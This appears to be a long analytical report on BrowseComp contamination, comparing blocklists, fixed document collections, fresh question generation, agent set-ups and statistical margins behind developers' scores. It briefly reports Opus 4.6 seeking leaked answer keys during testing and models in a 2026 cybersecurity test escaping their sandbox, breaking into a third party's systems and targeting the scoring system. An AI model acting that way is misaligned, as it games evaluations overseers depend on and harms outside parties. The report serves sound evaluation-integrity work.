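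The filter also hides every page that mentions BrowseComp without revealing answers. For example, if the best source for a question about a computer scientist's early career is her home page, and she lists a paper about BrowseComp there, the model cannot read any of the page. This is probably rare, but it will become more common as more people write about the test.

Anthropic re-ran BrowseComp on its earlier models with the improved blocklist, but it also changed when the models summarized their earlier work and let all of them decide how long to think, so the new scores don't isolate the blocklist's effect. The card's BrowseComp section also doesn't mention a transcript review like the one for Humanity's Last Exam, so a leaked answer that got past both layers could still have received credit.

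### Replacing the web with a fixed collection

BrowseComp-Plus, released by Chen and colleagues in August 2025, replaces the live web with 100,195 saved documents, so every model searches the same material and nothing published later can leak into it. It uses the 830 BrowseComp questions for which annotators had confirmed a full set of supporting pages.

Fourteen university students spent more than 400 hours on the annotation. For each clue in a question, they marked the passage that supported it, and they checked that the passages together were enough to answer the question. If the pages o3 had suggested weren't enough, they searched for others for at least 20 minutes before giving up. When annotators checked samples of each other's work, they agreed more than 80% of the time on average.

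A collection of only supporting documents would be too easy to search, so the researchers added distractors. GPT-4o split each question into about seven simpler searches, and the researchers collected up to 100 Google results for each search. The final collection averages about six supporting documents and 76 distractors per question.

#### How much the search engine matters

A fixed collection lets researchers change the search engine while keeping everything else the same. Chen and colleagues compared BM25, an older method that ranks documents by the words they share with the query, with neural search engines, which compare meanings. Qwen3-Embedding-8B performed best.

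| Model | Score with BM25 | Score with Qwen3-Embedding-8B | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.9% | 70.1% | 14.2 |
| o3 | 49.3% | 63.5% | 14.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.0% | 28.7% | 9.6 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5% | 36.1% | 20.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6% | 35.4% | 20.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14.3% | 36.8% | 22.4 |

The better search engine more than doubled the scores of GPT-4.1 and the two Claude models. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat those three models with BM25 but scored lower than all of them with the neural engine. A BrowseComp score from the live web also depends on both the search engine and the model.

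How much the search engine affects a score depends on the model, because a strong model can partly make up for a weak engine. With BM25, GPT-5 ran about 23 searches per question and scored almost four times as high as GPT-4.1, which ran about 10.

Finding the right documents is still most of the task. When Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 all the supporting documents, it answered 93.5% of the questions correctly. So most of its errors in the ordinary runs came from failing to find the evidence, because of either its own queries or the search engine's results.

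#### What a fixed collection costs

The collection of 100,000 documents is tiny compared with the web and includes full evidence for every question. To see whether size mattered, the researchers added documents from a public dataset, bringing the total to about 9.8 million. That is nearly 100 times the original size, though the paper describes it as roughly ten times.

The open model Qwen3-32B's score fell from 10.4% to 7.1% with the neural engine and rose from 3.5% to 5.4% with BM25. Chen and colleagues concluded that the original collection was large enough for reliable comparisons. However, they tested only two models at the larger size, and neither scored above 11%, so this is weak evidence about models as capable as GPT-5 or Opus 4.6.

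Tool design also affects the score. In the main experiments, models received only the first 512 tokens of each of the top five results. When GPT-4.1 could also open full documents, its score rose from 35.4% to 43.6%.

A model tested on a fixed collection of pages can still use answers it learned in training, because the questions come from BrowseComp. The collection could also include a leaked answer that was online when the researchers gathered the pages, although they could delete it once for everyone. BrowseComp-Plus can also cause new leaks for developers who test on the live web. Anthropic's BrowseComp blocklist includes the ID of the paper that introduced BrowseComp-Plus.

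#### Current results

The conference version by Chen and colleagues, published in July 2026, still gives 70.1% as GPT-5's score with the better engine. Wizwand's *Web-based Question Answering on BrowseComp-plus*, a page that collects published scores, lists a newer result of 78.4% for GPT-5 with a search system from Mixedbread. That result is dated January 2026, before the release of Opus 4.6.

Wizwand also lists GPT-5 with Qwen3-Embedding-8B at 71.7% instead of the paper's 70.1%, although the average number of searches and the share of supporting documents found match the paper's. A different grader probably explains the gap. According to Tevatron's *BrowseComp-Plus Leaderboard*, Qwen3-32B is now the preferred grader for the official ranking because GPT-4.1 might not remain available. If the grader does explain the gap, changing it raised the score by 1.6 points, more than six times Anthropic's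 correction to Opus 4.6's score.

### Writing fresh questions

New questions about recent events can avoid both training contamination and leaked copies, at least for a while. People wrote the questions for *LiveBrowseComp*, while Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) at Tencent automated the process for *EvoBrowseComp*. They produced 400 questions in English and 400 in Chinese, and cited the leaked BrowseComp answers as a reason for doing so.

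Three AI agents, all running DeepSeek-V3.2, write the questions:

1. The writing agent starts from a person, organization or event recently in the news. It searches the web for connected facts and combines them into a question whose answer depends on something from 2026.
2. The filtering agent checks the new facts against other sources and discards older facts that are too well known.
3. The guidance agent maps the steps needed to reach the answer. It looks for unnecessary clues and shortcuts, then tells the writing agent what to change.

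The agents go through at least five rounds for each question. Six language models then try to answer it three times each. The researchers discard the question if more than 80% of these 18 attempts give the same wrong answer, because that answer may also fit the clues. They also discard it if all six models can answer it.

#### How good the questions are

People checked a random sample of 400 questions. They found the supporting facts entirely correct for 94.2% of the questions and judged 90.8% unambiguous and consistent with those facts. The answer always followed from the facts provided. 87.8% of the questions passed all three checks.

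This means that about one question in eight has a flaw, although the researchers present it as a sign of quality. By comparison, Opus 4.6 is known to have used leaked answers on about 1% of the BrowseComp questions in its multi-agent runs. A flawed question may still have a correct answer, and all the models face the same flaws, so comparisons between models should be affected less than the scores themselves. However, the checkers worked from the agents' own evidence and could easily have missed a second answer that fits.

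The questions are certainly hard. Six people tried 100 each without AI assistance and solved 22% within the two-hour limit.

#### How models did

| Model | With search, English | With search, Chinese | No tools, English | No tools, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.2% | 38.3% | 9.0% | 14.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.8% | 36.8% | 6.0% | 8.8% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 42.0% | 34.5% | 2.9% | 3.1% |
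| GLM-5 | 39.2% | 30.5% | 1.1% | 2.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 23.0% | 30.5% | 6.3% | 10.3% |

Opus 4.6 scored 44.8% on EvoBrowseComp, far below its 83.7% on BrowseComp, but it worked under much tighter limits. EvoBrowseComp allows 40 tool calls and 128,000 tokens of context, while Anthropic's single-agent BrowseComp runs could use 10 million tokens in total. Opus 4.6 exceeded the call limit on 26.2% of the English questions. Even if more calls had let it solve all of those, its score would have been at most 71%.

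The limit lowered some models' scores much more. DeepSeek-V4-Flash exceeded it on three-quarters of the English questions at maximum reasoning effort and scored 16.5%, compared with 34.5% at the next lower setting.

The no-tools scores show that some questions are guessable. DeepSeek-V3.2 came out in 2025, so it cannot have learned facts from 2026 in training, but it still answered 6.3% of the English questions and 10.3% of the Chinese ones correctly. It may have had an advantage because it also wrote the questions.

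The scores are also less precise than BrowseComp's because each language has only 400 questions. A score near 46% has a 95% margin of error of about plus or minus 4.9 points, so the 1.4-point difference between Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6 in English could easily be due to chance.

#### How long the questions stay fresh

The process took about 40,000 GPU hours, or 50 for each published question. The researchers say regeneration is possible "at minimal cost" because it needs no human writers, but they also give the high cost as a reason to update the test only once a year.

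A year is a long time for a test to stay public. The researchers released the questions on Hugging Face, where Opus 4.6 reportedly found a copy of BrowseComp's encrypted answers. They plan to use each update to remove questions that most leading models can answer without tools. That would catch questions whose answers the models learned in training, but not questions whose answers they can find only by searching.

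### Keeping the questions private

If the questions and answers never appear online, a model can search the open web without finding them. The evaluator doesn't need to block pages or replace the web, and the questions can stay in use for longer.

When a test is private, outsiders cannot examine the questions or repeat the test. Chen and colleagues could look for the evidence behind BrowseComp's answers only because the dataset was public. Each use also makes a private test a little less private, because a developer that runs the model on its own servers can record the questions, and a search company receives whatever parts of them the model puts in its queries.

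Wang and colleagues suggest a compromise for public tests, in which hosts require users to register and agree not to repost the questions. A login requirement was reportedly one of the obstacles in Opus 4.6's 16 failed searches for the answer key.

According to *Benchmark Contamination*, a private test set closes only one of five routes by which answers can reach a model, namely training on the questions themselves. The other four remain open:

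- The model may have trained on the web pages from which the writers made the questions.
- It may have trained on data from after the event that settled the answer, which matters mainly for forecasting tests.
- It may have practiced on so many similar questions that it can exploit their usual pattern.
- It may obtain the answer during the test.

The last point is too pessimistic for cases like Opus 4.6's. Keeping questions private does prevent a model from finding leaked answers on the web, as long as nobody posts a copy, but it doesn't help if the evaluator leaves the answers in files the model can open.

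Even storing the answers separately may not be enough if a model can break into other systems. In July 2026, models taking a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and broke into a third party's systems. The testers had deliberately relaxed the safety settings. In its first disclosure, OpenAI reported that the models had reached an answer key, while independent investigators concluded that the models had targeted the scoring system.

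An evaluator could also combine private and fresh questions. *Benchmark Contamination* recommends publishing the procedure for generating questions, so that others can make new ones. The evaluator could run EvoBrowseComp's procedure, keep the resulting questions private and retire them after one round of testing. To compare models fairly, the evaluator would have to test them all in that round, with the same search engine and limits.

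## Comparing BrowseComp scores from different developers

Each AI company tests its own model on BrowseComp with its own search tools, limits and rules, and usually copies its rivals' scores from their announcements. Google DeepMind's model card *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026), for example, lists Opus 4.6 at 84.0%, which was Anthropic's figure before the correction.

### Opus 4.6 and its rivals in early 2026

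In the first months of 2026, Opus 4.6 competed with GPT-5.4 from OpenAI, Gemini 3.1 Pro from Google and Kimi K2.5 from Moonshot AI, a Chinese company that lets anyone download the model. The GPT-5.4 scores below come from OpenAI's launch post, *Introducing GPT-5.4*. *Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026) introduced Moonshot's model and Agent Swarm, a mode in which the model splits a task into parts and hands them to sub-agents that work in parallel.

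Other details about Kimi K2.5 are second-hand. The Agent Swarm score comes from the Prompt Engineering Guide, a website about using language models, and the step limits come from *Kimi K2.5*, a page by the software vendor Morph. Moonshot's notes on how it ran the tests come from the hosting company DeepInfra, which republishes them. "Not stated" in the tables means that these sources don't give the information.

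| Model | Score | Agents | Tools | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 83.73% | One | Search, page fetching, code | 10 million tokens |
| Opus 4.6 | 86.57% | Orchestrator and subagents | The same, for subagents only | 1 million tokens for the orchestrator, total not stated |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.7% | Not stated | ChatGPT search, others not stated | Not stated |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 89.3% | Not stated | ChatGPT search, others not stated | Not stated |
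| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.9% | Not stated | Search, browsing, Python | Not stated |
| Kimi K2.5 | 74.9% | One | Search, browsing, code | Not stated |
| Kimi K2.5 | 78.4% | Main agent and sub-agents | Search, browsing, code | 15 steps for the main agent, 100 for each sub-agent |

The second table covers protection against leaked answers.

| Model | Blocklist on BrowseComp | Transcript screening | Later correction |
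|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Yes | Yes | −0.24 points in both set-ups |
| GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 Pro | Yes | Not stated | None stated |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Not stated | Not stated | None stated |
| Kimi K2.5 | Not stated | Not stated | None stated |

If a company doesn't mention a blocklist, that is only weak evidence that it didn't use one. Google DeepMind's card lists the set-up for Humanity's Last Exam as "Search (blocklist) + Code" and for BrowseComp as "Search + Python + Browse". Google may have used no blocklist on BrowseComp, or it may have omitted it to keep the label short. The card refers readers to a separate page for its methods. Moonshot's notes, as reproduced by DeepInfra, mention blocking Hugging Face in connection with Humanity's Last Exam.

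OpenAI gives more detail. It blocked websites that contained the test's answers, and it used a longer blocklist for GPT-5.4 than for GPT-5.2. It also warns that the two scores reflect changes in its search system and the web, as well as the model. GPT-5.4 scored 16.9 points higher than GPT-5.2, and the real improvement was slightly larger if the shorter blocklist let more leaked answers through. The post does not name the blocked sites, so outsiders cannot check the list for gaps.

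The models' ranking depends on which set-up a company picks for its rival. Google compared Gemini 3.1 Pro's 85.9% with Opus 4.6's single-agent score, which put Gemini ahead by about two points. Opus 4.6's multi-agent score was higher than Gemini's both before and after the correction. Google DeepMind's product page, *Gemini 3.1 Pro*, has the same comparison. Google's choice may have been reasonable, since its own run may also have used one agent, but the card does not say how many agents it used.

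### What changes a score most

Some differences between set-ups change scores by far more than the 0.24 points that Anthropic deducted. The table ranks them by size, using comparisons in which the difference was the only change or the main one.

| What changed | Comparison | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.7 |
| Model, at equal average token use | Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 | About 20 |
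| Search engine | Six models on BrowseComp-Plus | 9.6 to 22.4 |
| Handling of a full context | Kimi K2.5 | 14.3 |
| Token limit, from 1 to 10 million | Sonnet 4.6 | 9.3 |
| Version of the model | GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 Pro | 6.6 |
| Number of agents | Five models | 2.8 to 8.1 |
| Removal of known leaked answers | Opus 4.6 | 0.24 |

The model usually has the largest effect on the score. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 differ by 20 points at equal token use but by only 15.9 points when their best scores are compared, probably because Opus 4.5 needed more tokens to reach its best score.

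#### Token limits

Sonnet 4.6 gained 9.3 points, or roughly three points for each doubling of the token limit. If two developers tested equally good models but one allowed twice as many tokens, their scores could differ by more than ten times the size of Anthropic's correction. OpenAI's launch post and Google's model card do not include their token limits, so readers cannot adjust the scores for the difference.

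Anthropic found that a higher limit on BrowseComp helped Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 but not Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model.

The effect also appears on DeepSearchQA, which asks for complete lists of answers. Opus 4.6's best single-agent score was 91.3% when it could summarize its earlier work and continue. For the Opus 4.8 card, Anthropic gave Opus 4.6 1 million tokens without such summaries, and it scored 88.7%. Anthropic attributes the lower scores of its older models in that card to the tighter settings.

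#### Running out of room

Opus 4.6 handled long searches by summarizing its earlier work. Kimi K2.5 instead used what Moonshot calls a "discard-all" strategy on BrowseComp, which clears earlier tool results so the model can continue. On Kimi K2.5's other search tests, Moonshot counted any task that exceeded the context window as a failure, according to DeepInfra's copy of the notes.

Agent Swarm's gain depends on which single-agent score it is compared with. The Prompt Engineering Guide credits it with a gain of 17.8 points, from 60.6% for one agent to 78.4%, but the 60.6% appears to come from a run without context management. A single agent with context management scored 74.9%, which reduces the gain to 3.5 points. The second comparison is closer to Anthropic's, because Opus 4.6 also had context compaction in its single-agent runs.

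As the guide points out, the swarm is also a way of managing context, since each sub-agent works on its part of the task in a separate context. Much of the apparent benefit of more agents may therefore come from the extra context space, which a single agent can also get by summarizing or discarding old text.

#### More agents

All five models with comparable figures did better with several agents.

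| Model | One agent | Best multi-agent score | Gain in points | Net reduction in wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 74.01% | 82.07% | 8.1 | 31% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 74.9% | 78.4% | 3.5 | 14% |
| Opus 4.6 | 83.73% | 86.57% | 2.8 | 17% |
| Opus 4.8 | 84.3% | 88.5% | 4.2 | 27% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 88.0% | 93.3% | 5.3 | 44% |

The last column adjusts for high-scoring models having less room to improve. By that measure, Mythos 5 gained the most from extra agents and Kimi K2.5 the least. The comparison is rough because the developers also changed the budgets, and the effect of extra agents is hard to separate from the effect of the tokens they use.

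For Opus 4.8, Anthropic describes three ways of organizing the agents:

- **Orchestrator with blocking subagents:** one instance hands out the work and waits until every subagent has finished. It has no search tools of its own and no token limit. This set-up scored 88.5%.
- **Fixed team:** three or five instances see the full question, have the same tools and send each other messages. One of them leads and submits the answer. Each may use 1 million tokens. The team of five scored 85.4%.
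- **Asynchronous subagents:** the lead can search for itself while its subagents work. It can run up to four at a time and 20 in total, and they see only the instructions it gives them.

The orchestrator for Opus 4.8 resembles the one Anthropic used for Opus 4.6, but the Opus 4.6 version was limited to 1 million tokens and summarized its work more often. The larger multi-agent gain for Opus 4.8 may therefore come from the looser limits rather than better coordination between agents.

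The team of five agents scored 1.1 points more than the single agent, although its combined limit was 5 million tokens and the single agent's was 10 million. Anthropic reports that the multi-agent set-ups still used more tokens, presumably because agents finish most questions long before reaching the limit, and five agents use more tokens than one. The lead of 1.1 points is about 14 questions, which is small enough to be due to chance.

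The difference in speed is much clearer, with the team taking about 20% as long as the single agent on average. Anthropic calculated the times from token counts, fixed processing speeds and the measured running time of the tools, so that a busy server would not distort them. The team was no faster on questions that earlier Claude models always got right, but it was typically about three times as fast on questions those models got right less than half the time. A user who needs an answer quickly might value the extra speed more than a point or two of accuracy.

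Anthropic re-ran its older models under new settings for the Opus 4.8 card, so their scores there differ from those in earlier cards. Subtracting Opus 4.6's 83.73% from Opus 4.8's 84.3% is therefore a misleading way to measure progress, even though both numbers come from the same company.

### How to judge a lead

When one model scores higher than another, three calculations help to show how much the difference is worth.

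1. Turn the lead into questions by multiplying the difference in percentage points by 12.66.
2. Compare it with the sampling error of the difference between the two scores.
3. Work out how many undetected leaked answers would cancel it.

If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the scores as fractions and *n* is 1,266, the 95% margin for the difference between two independent scores is

1.96 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) ÷ *n* + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂) ÷ *n*)

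For two scores near 86%, the margin of error on the difference is about 2.7 points, or 34 questions. As with Opus 4.6's two set-ups, the true margin is smaller when both models answered the same questions, but calculating it requires question-by-question results, which developers rarely publish.

The third calculation depends on how often the model would have found the answer without the leak. If it would have solved a share *s* of the leaked questions anyway, the number of leaked answers that cancels a lead is

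lead in questions ÷ (1 − *s*)

On average, each leaked answer adds a full question to the score if *s* is zero, but only 3/11 of a question if *s* is 8/11, the success rate in Opus 4.6's re-runs.

#### Mythos Preview against Opus 4.6

Claude Mythos Preview scored 86.9% with one agent, and Opus 4.6's corrected multi-agent score is 86.57%. If Anthropic tested Mythos Preview once on each question, the model got 1,100 right, four more than Opus 4.6's 1,096.

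The four-question lead is far below the margin of about 33 questions for these two scores. Question-by-question results would not make the lead statistically significant either. Even if the models disagreed on only four questions and Mythos Preview got all four right, chance alone would produce a split that uneven, in one direction or the other, one time in eight. The usual standard is one in 20. A lead must be at least six questions to meet it, and a six-question lead does so only if there are no disagreements in the other direction.

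Between four and 15 undetected leaked answers in Mythos Preview's runs would also cancel Mythos Preview's lead. Fifteen is 1.2% of the test, not far above the 0.87% that Anthropic found in Opus 4.6's multi-agent runs. Mythos Preview had fewer chances to come across a leak because it used only 226,000 tokens per question, but answers from its training may have helped it. Undetected leaks in Opus 4.6's runs would make Mythos Preview's lead larger than it looks.

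Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 are best read as tied in accuracy, though they reached their scores in very different ways. According to Anthropic, Mythos Preview worked alone with a limit of 3 million tokens, while Opus 4.6 needed a team of agents.

#### Other leads

The same calculations give very different results for other pairs of models. The last column shows the range of results, from every leaked answer being decisive to leaks helping as little as they did in Opus 4.6's re-runs. In both cases, only the leading model is assumed to have benefited from leaks.

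| Lead | Questions | Points | Sampling margin in points | Leaked answers that would cancel it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview over Opus 4.6, multi-agent | 4 | 0.3 | 2.6 | 4 to 15 |
| Opus 4.6, single-agent, over GPT-5.4 | 13 | 1.0 | 2.9 | 13 to 48 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro over Opus 4.6, single-agent | 27 or 28 | 2.2 | 2.8 | 27 to 103 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro over Opus 4.6, multi-agent | 34 or 35 | 2.7 | 2.5 | 34 to 128 |
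| Mythos Preview over Opus 4.6, single-agent | 40 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 40 to 147 |

Only the last two leads exceed the sampling margin. Gemini's lead over the single-agent Opus 4.6 might also be statistically significant in a question-by-question comparison, but the published figures are not enough to tell. Before its correction, Opus 4.6 led GPT-5.4 by 16 questions, which was already within the margin. The correction removed almost a fifth of that lead.

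When Pang and colleagues tested models without protection against leaks, the leak rates corresponded to about 27 to 142 questions. Leaks added about five points to the score of the worst-affected model, Agents-A1. Losing that many points would put GPT-5.4 Pro below the multi-agent Opus 4.6. But OpenAI used a blocklist, so another model's unprotected results are a poor guide to OpenAI's runs.

If a lead passes all three checks, one tested system probably beat the other, but the checks cannot determine whether the model, the search engine or the token limit was responsible.

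### Whether BrowseComp is close to saturation

In April 2026, when its best model scored 86.9% on BrowseComp, Anthropic judged that the benchmark was close to saturation with its search tools. Scores have risen since then. Steel.dev's leaderboard and *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, a DeepLearning.AI article, both report a score of 90.8% for Claude Opus 5. Kimi K3, a downloadable model from July, has the highest score for a single agent or model in the table below.

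| Model | Score | Reported set-up |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 84.3% | One agent, 10 million tokens |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.4% | "xhigh" reasoning effort |
| Mythos Preview | 86.9% | One agent, 3 million tokens |
| Mythos 5 | 88.0% | One agent |
| Opus 4.8 | 88.5% | Orchestrator with no token limit, plus subagents |
| Opus 5 | 90.8% | One agent, 10 million tokens |
| Kimi K3 | 91.2% | Number of agents and token limit not stated |
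| Mythos 5 | 93.3% | Best multi-agent set-up |

The figures for Opus 5, Kimi K3 and GPT-5.5 come from Steel.dev, which collects scores that developers report. Steel.dev also lists the grader for Opus 5, which was Anthropic's own Opus 4.7.

Mythos Preview got about 166 questions wrong, and the Mythos 5 team got about 85 wrong. Errors fell by almost half, so scores had more room to improve in April than Anthropic's remark might suggest. That remark applied to Anthropic's own search tools at the time, and better tools or larger teams may have made it possible to answer questions that earlier models could not.

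Nobody has established the highest score a perfect searcher could get. Some reference answers may be wrong, and some supporting pages may have disappeared from the web. GPT-4.1 scored 93.5% on BrowseComp-Plus when given all the supporting documents, but a newer model would probably do better. The highest possible score could easily be a few points above the current best.

However, BrowseComp is already close to losing its usefulness for ranking the leading models. Kimi K3 leads Opus 5 by about five questions, but the sampling margin for scores that high is about 28 questions. To clearly beat a rival that scores 91%, a model would have to make about a quarter fewer errors. Leaked answers also matter more at high scores, because ten undetected leaks are a small share of the 1,266 questions but a substantial share of the 85 that the best set-up still gets wrong.

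BrowseComp remains useful for comparing weaker models and for measuring efficiency. Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 had similar best scores, but Opus 4.6 used nearly five times as many tokens even in its single-agent runs. Developers could also report how much time or money their models need to reach, say, 85%, which would keep the test informative after the top models' scores have become too close to tell them apart.

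### The cost of looking for leaks

A developer that searches its transcripts for leaked answers can lower its own score but will almost never raise it. A developer that does not search keeps any points its model gained from leaked answers, so it can rank higher in a published table even if its model is no better.

Anthropic's correction lowered Opus 4.6's score only slightly. The model stayed ahead of GPT-5.4, and Google's comparison continued to show the higher, uncorrected score. The publicity may have hurt Anthropic more. Context Studios called the episode an "integrity crisis", and the OECD's monitor listed it as a hazard. Companies that hadn't published such findings didn't get similar headlines about their BrowseComp scores.

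Developers have more reason to stay silent about retrieved answers when more questions are affected. A company that finds three affected questions loses a quarter of a point by reporting them and gains some credibility. If its model resembled Agents-A1, it would lose five points, enough to move it from first place in the early-2026 table to third.

However, it would be unfair to assume that other developers' scores include leaked answers just because they haven't reported any. A company that used a good blocklist may have had no leaks to correct, and OpenAI's longer blocklist for GPT-5.4 suggests it made some effort to prevent them. Companies may also screen transcripts without mentioning it. Deducting an assumed number of leaked answers from the score of every developer that hasn't reported leaks would penalize even those that had prevented them.

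Comparisons would be fairer if each developer published the number of flagged runs next to its score, even when that number is zero, and the rule for scoring them. Readers could then compare scores under the same rule. A count of zero would be informative only if the developer also described how it searched, because a poor search could miss runs that should have been flagged.

Revisions can also raise a score. In its GPT-5.4 post, OpenAI revised GPT-5.3-Codex's result on OSWorld-Verified, a test of operating a computer, from 64.7% to 74.0% because a new setting preserved the full resolution of screenshots. A company has a motive to look for settings that lowered its model's score, but screening for leaks offers no similar reward, so it needs some outside pressure.

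### Common rules or each developer's best set-up

An independent tester could remove many of these differences by running every model with the same search engine, budget, blocklist and grader. OpenRouter, which sells access to many developers' models, has done part of this for BrowseComp. It compared Opus 5, two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, using four search providers and several limits on search turns.

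OpenRouter's best result on 11 August 2026 was 89.0%, by Opus 5 with Perplexity's search service and up to 25 turns. The 95% range of 86.2% to 91.3% includes the 90.8% that Anthropic reported, so the test gives no reason to doubt Anthropic's figure, but the range is too wide to confirm it closely. A run on all 1,266 questions would have given a narrower range, so OpenRouter probably used about 600 of them.

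The highest of many results also tends to be partly due to luck. With four models, four providers and several search limits, one combination is likely to score above its true average. The same applies when a developer tries several token limits and publishes the best score, as Anthropic did for Opus 4.6.

An outside test can produce a lower score than the developer's without either being wrong. *LiveBrowseComp*, for example, measured Sonnet 4.6 at 69.3% on BrowseComp, against Anthropic's corrected 74.01%. The difference could come from the search service, the budget or the instructions, so it does not show that Anthropic's score was inflated.

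A shared grader would also help, because developers choose the language models that grade their answers. On DRACO, a test of long research reports, this choice can shift scores by 10 to 25 points without changing the systems' ranking, according to Anthropic's account of the test's paper. The effect should be much smaller on BrowseComp, because its short answers leave a grader less room for interpretation.

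The argument for letting developers choose their own set-ups is that people use a model together with its tools. Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 to direct a swarm of sub-agents, and a shared test limited to one agent would not measure that ability. OpenAI tested GPT-5.4 with the search tool from ChatGPT, which many of its customers have. A set-up that suits one model can also handicap another, so giving every model the same set-up is not necessarily fair.

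Outside testers may also fail to elicit a model's best performance. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, OpenAI reported 75.1% for GPT-5.4, but Anthropic measured 68.3% when it ran the model under the standard limits. Anthropic also struggled to reproduce earlier results for Gemini 3.1 Pro, including its own. An outside score can also be higher than the developer's. On the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, the outside group MathArena measured 47.0% for Opus 4.6, while Anthropic measured 42.3%.

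A developer's best set-up can cost far more than a typical customer would pay. GPT-5.4 Pro answered about 84 more BrowseComp questions than GPT-5.4, but OpenAI charges 12 times as much per token for it. Few users would also let a model use 10 million tokens on one question. These scores are closer to an upper limit on what the product can do than to its everyday performance.

The two kinds of test could complement each other if developers published one extra result. Alongside its best score, each developer could report a BrowseComp run with a single agent, a modest token limit and a search service that anyone can buy, and give the average cost per question. An outside group could then repeat that run at reasonable expense. If its score was far below the developer's, the group could compare the two sets of transcripts to look for the reason.
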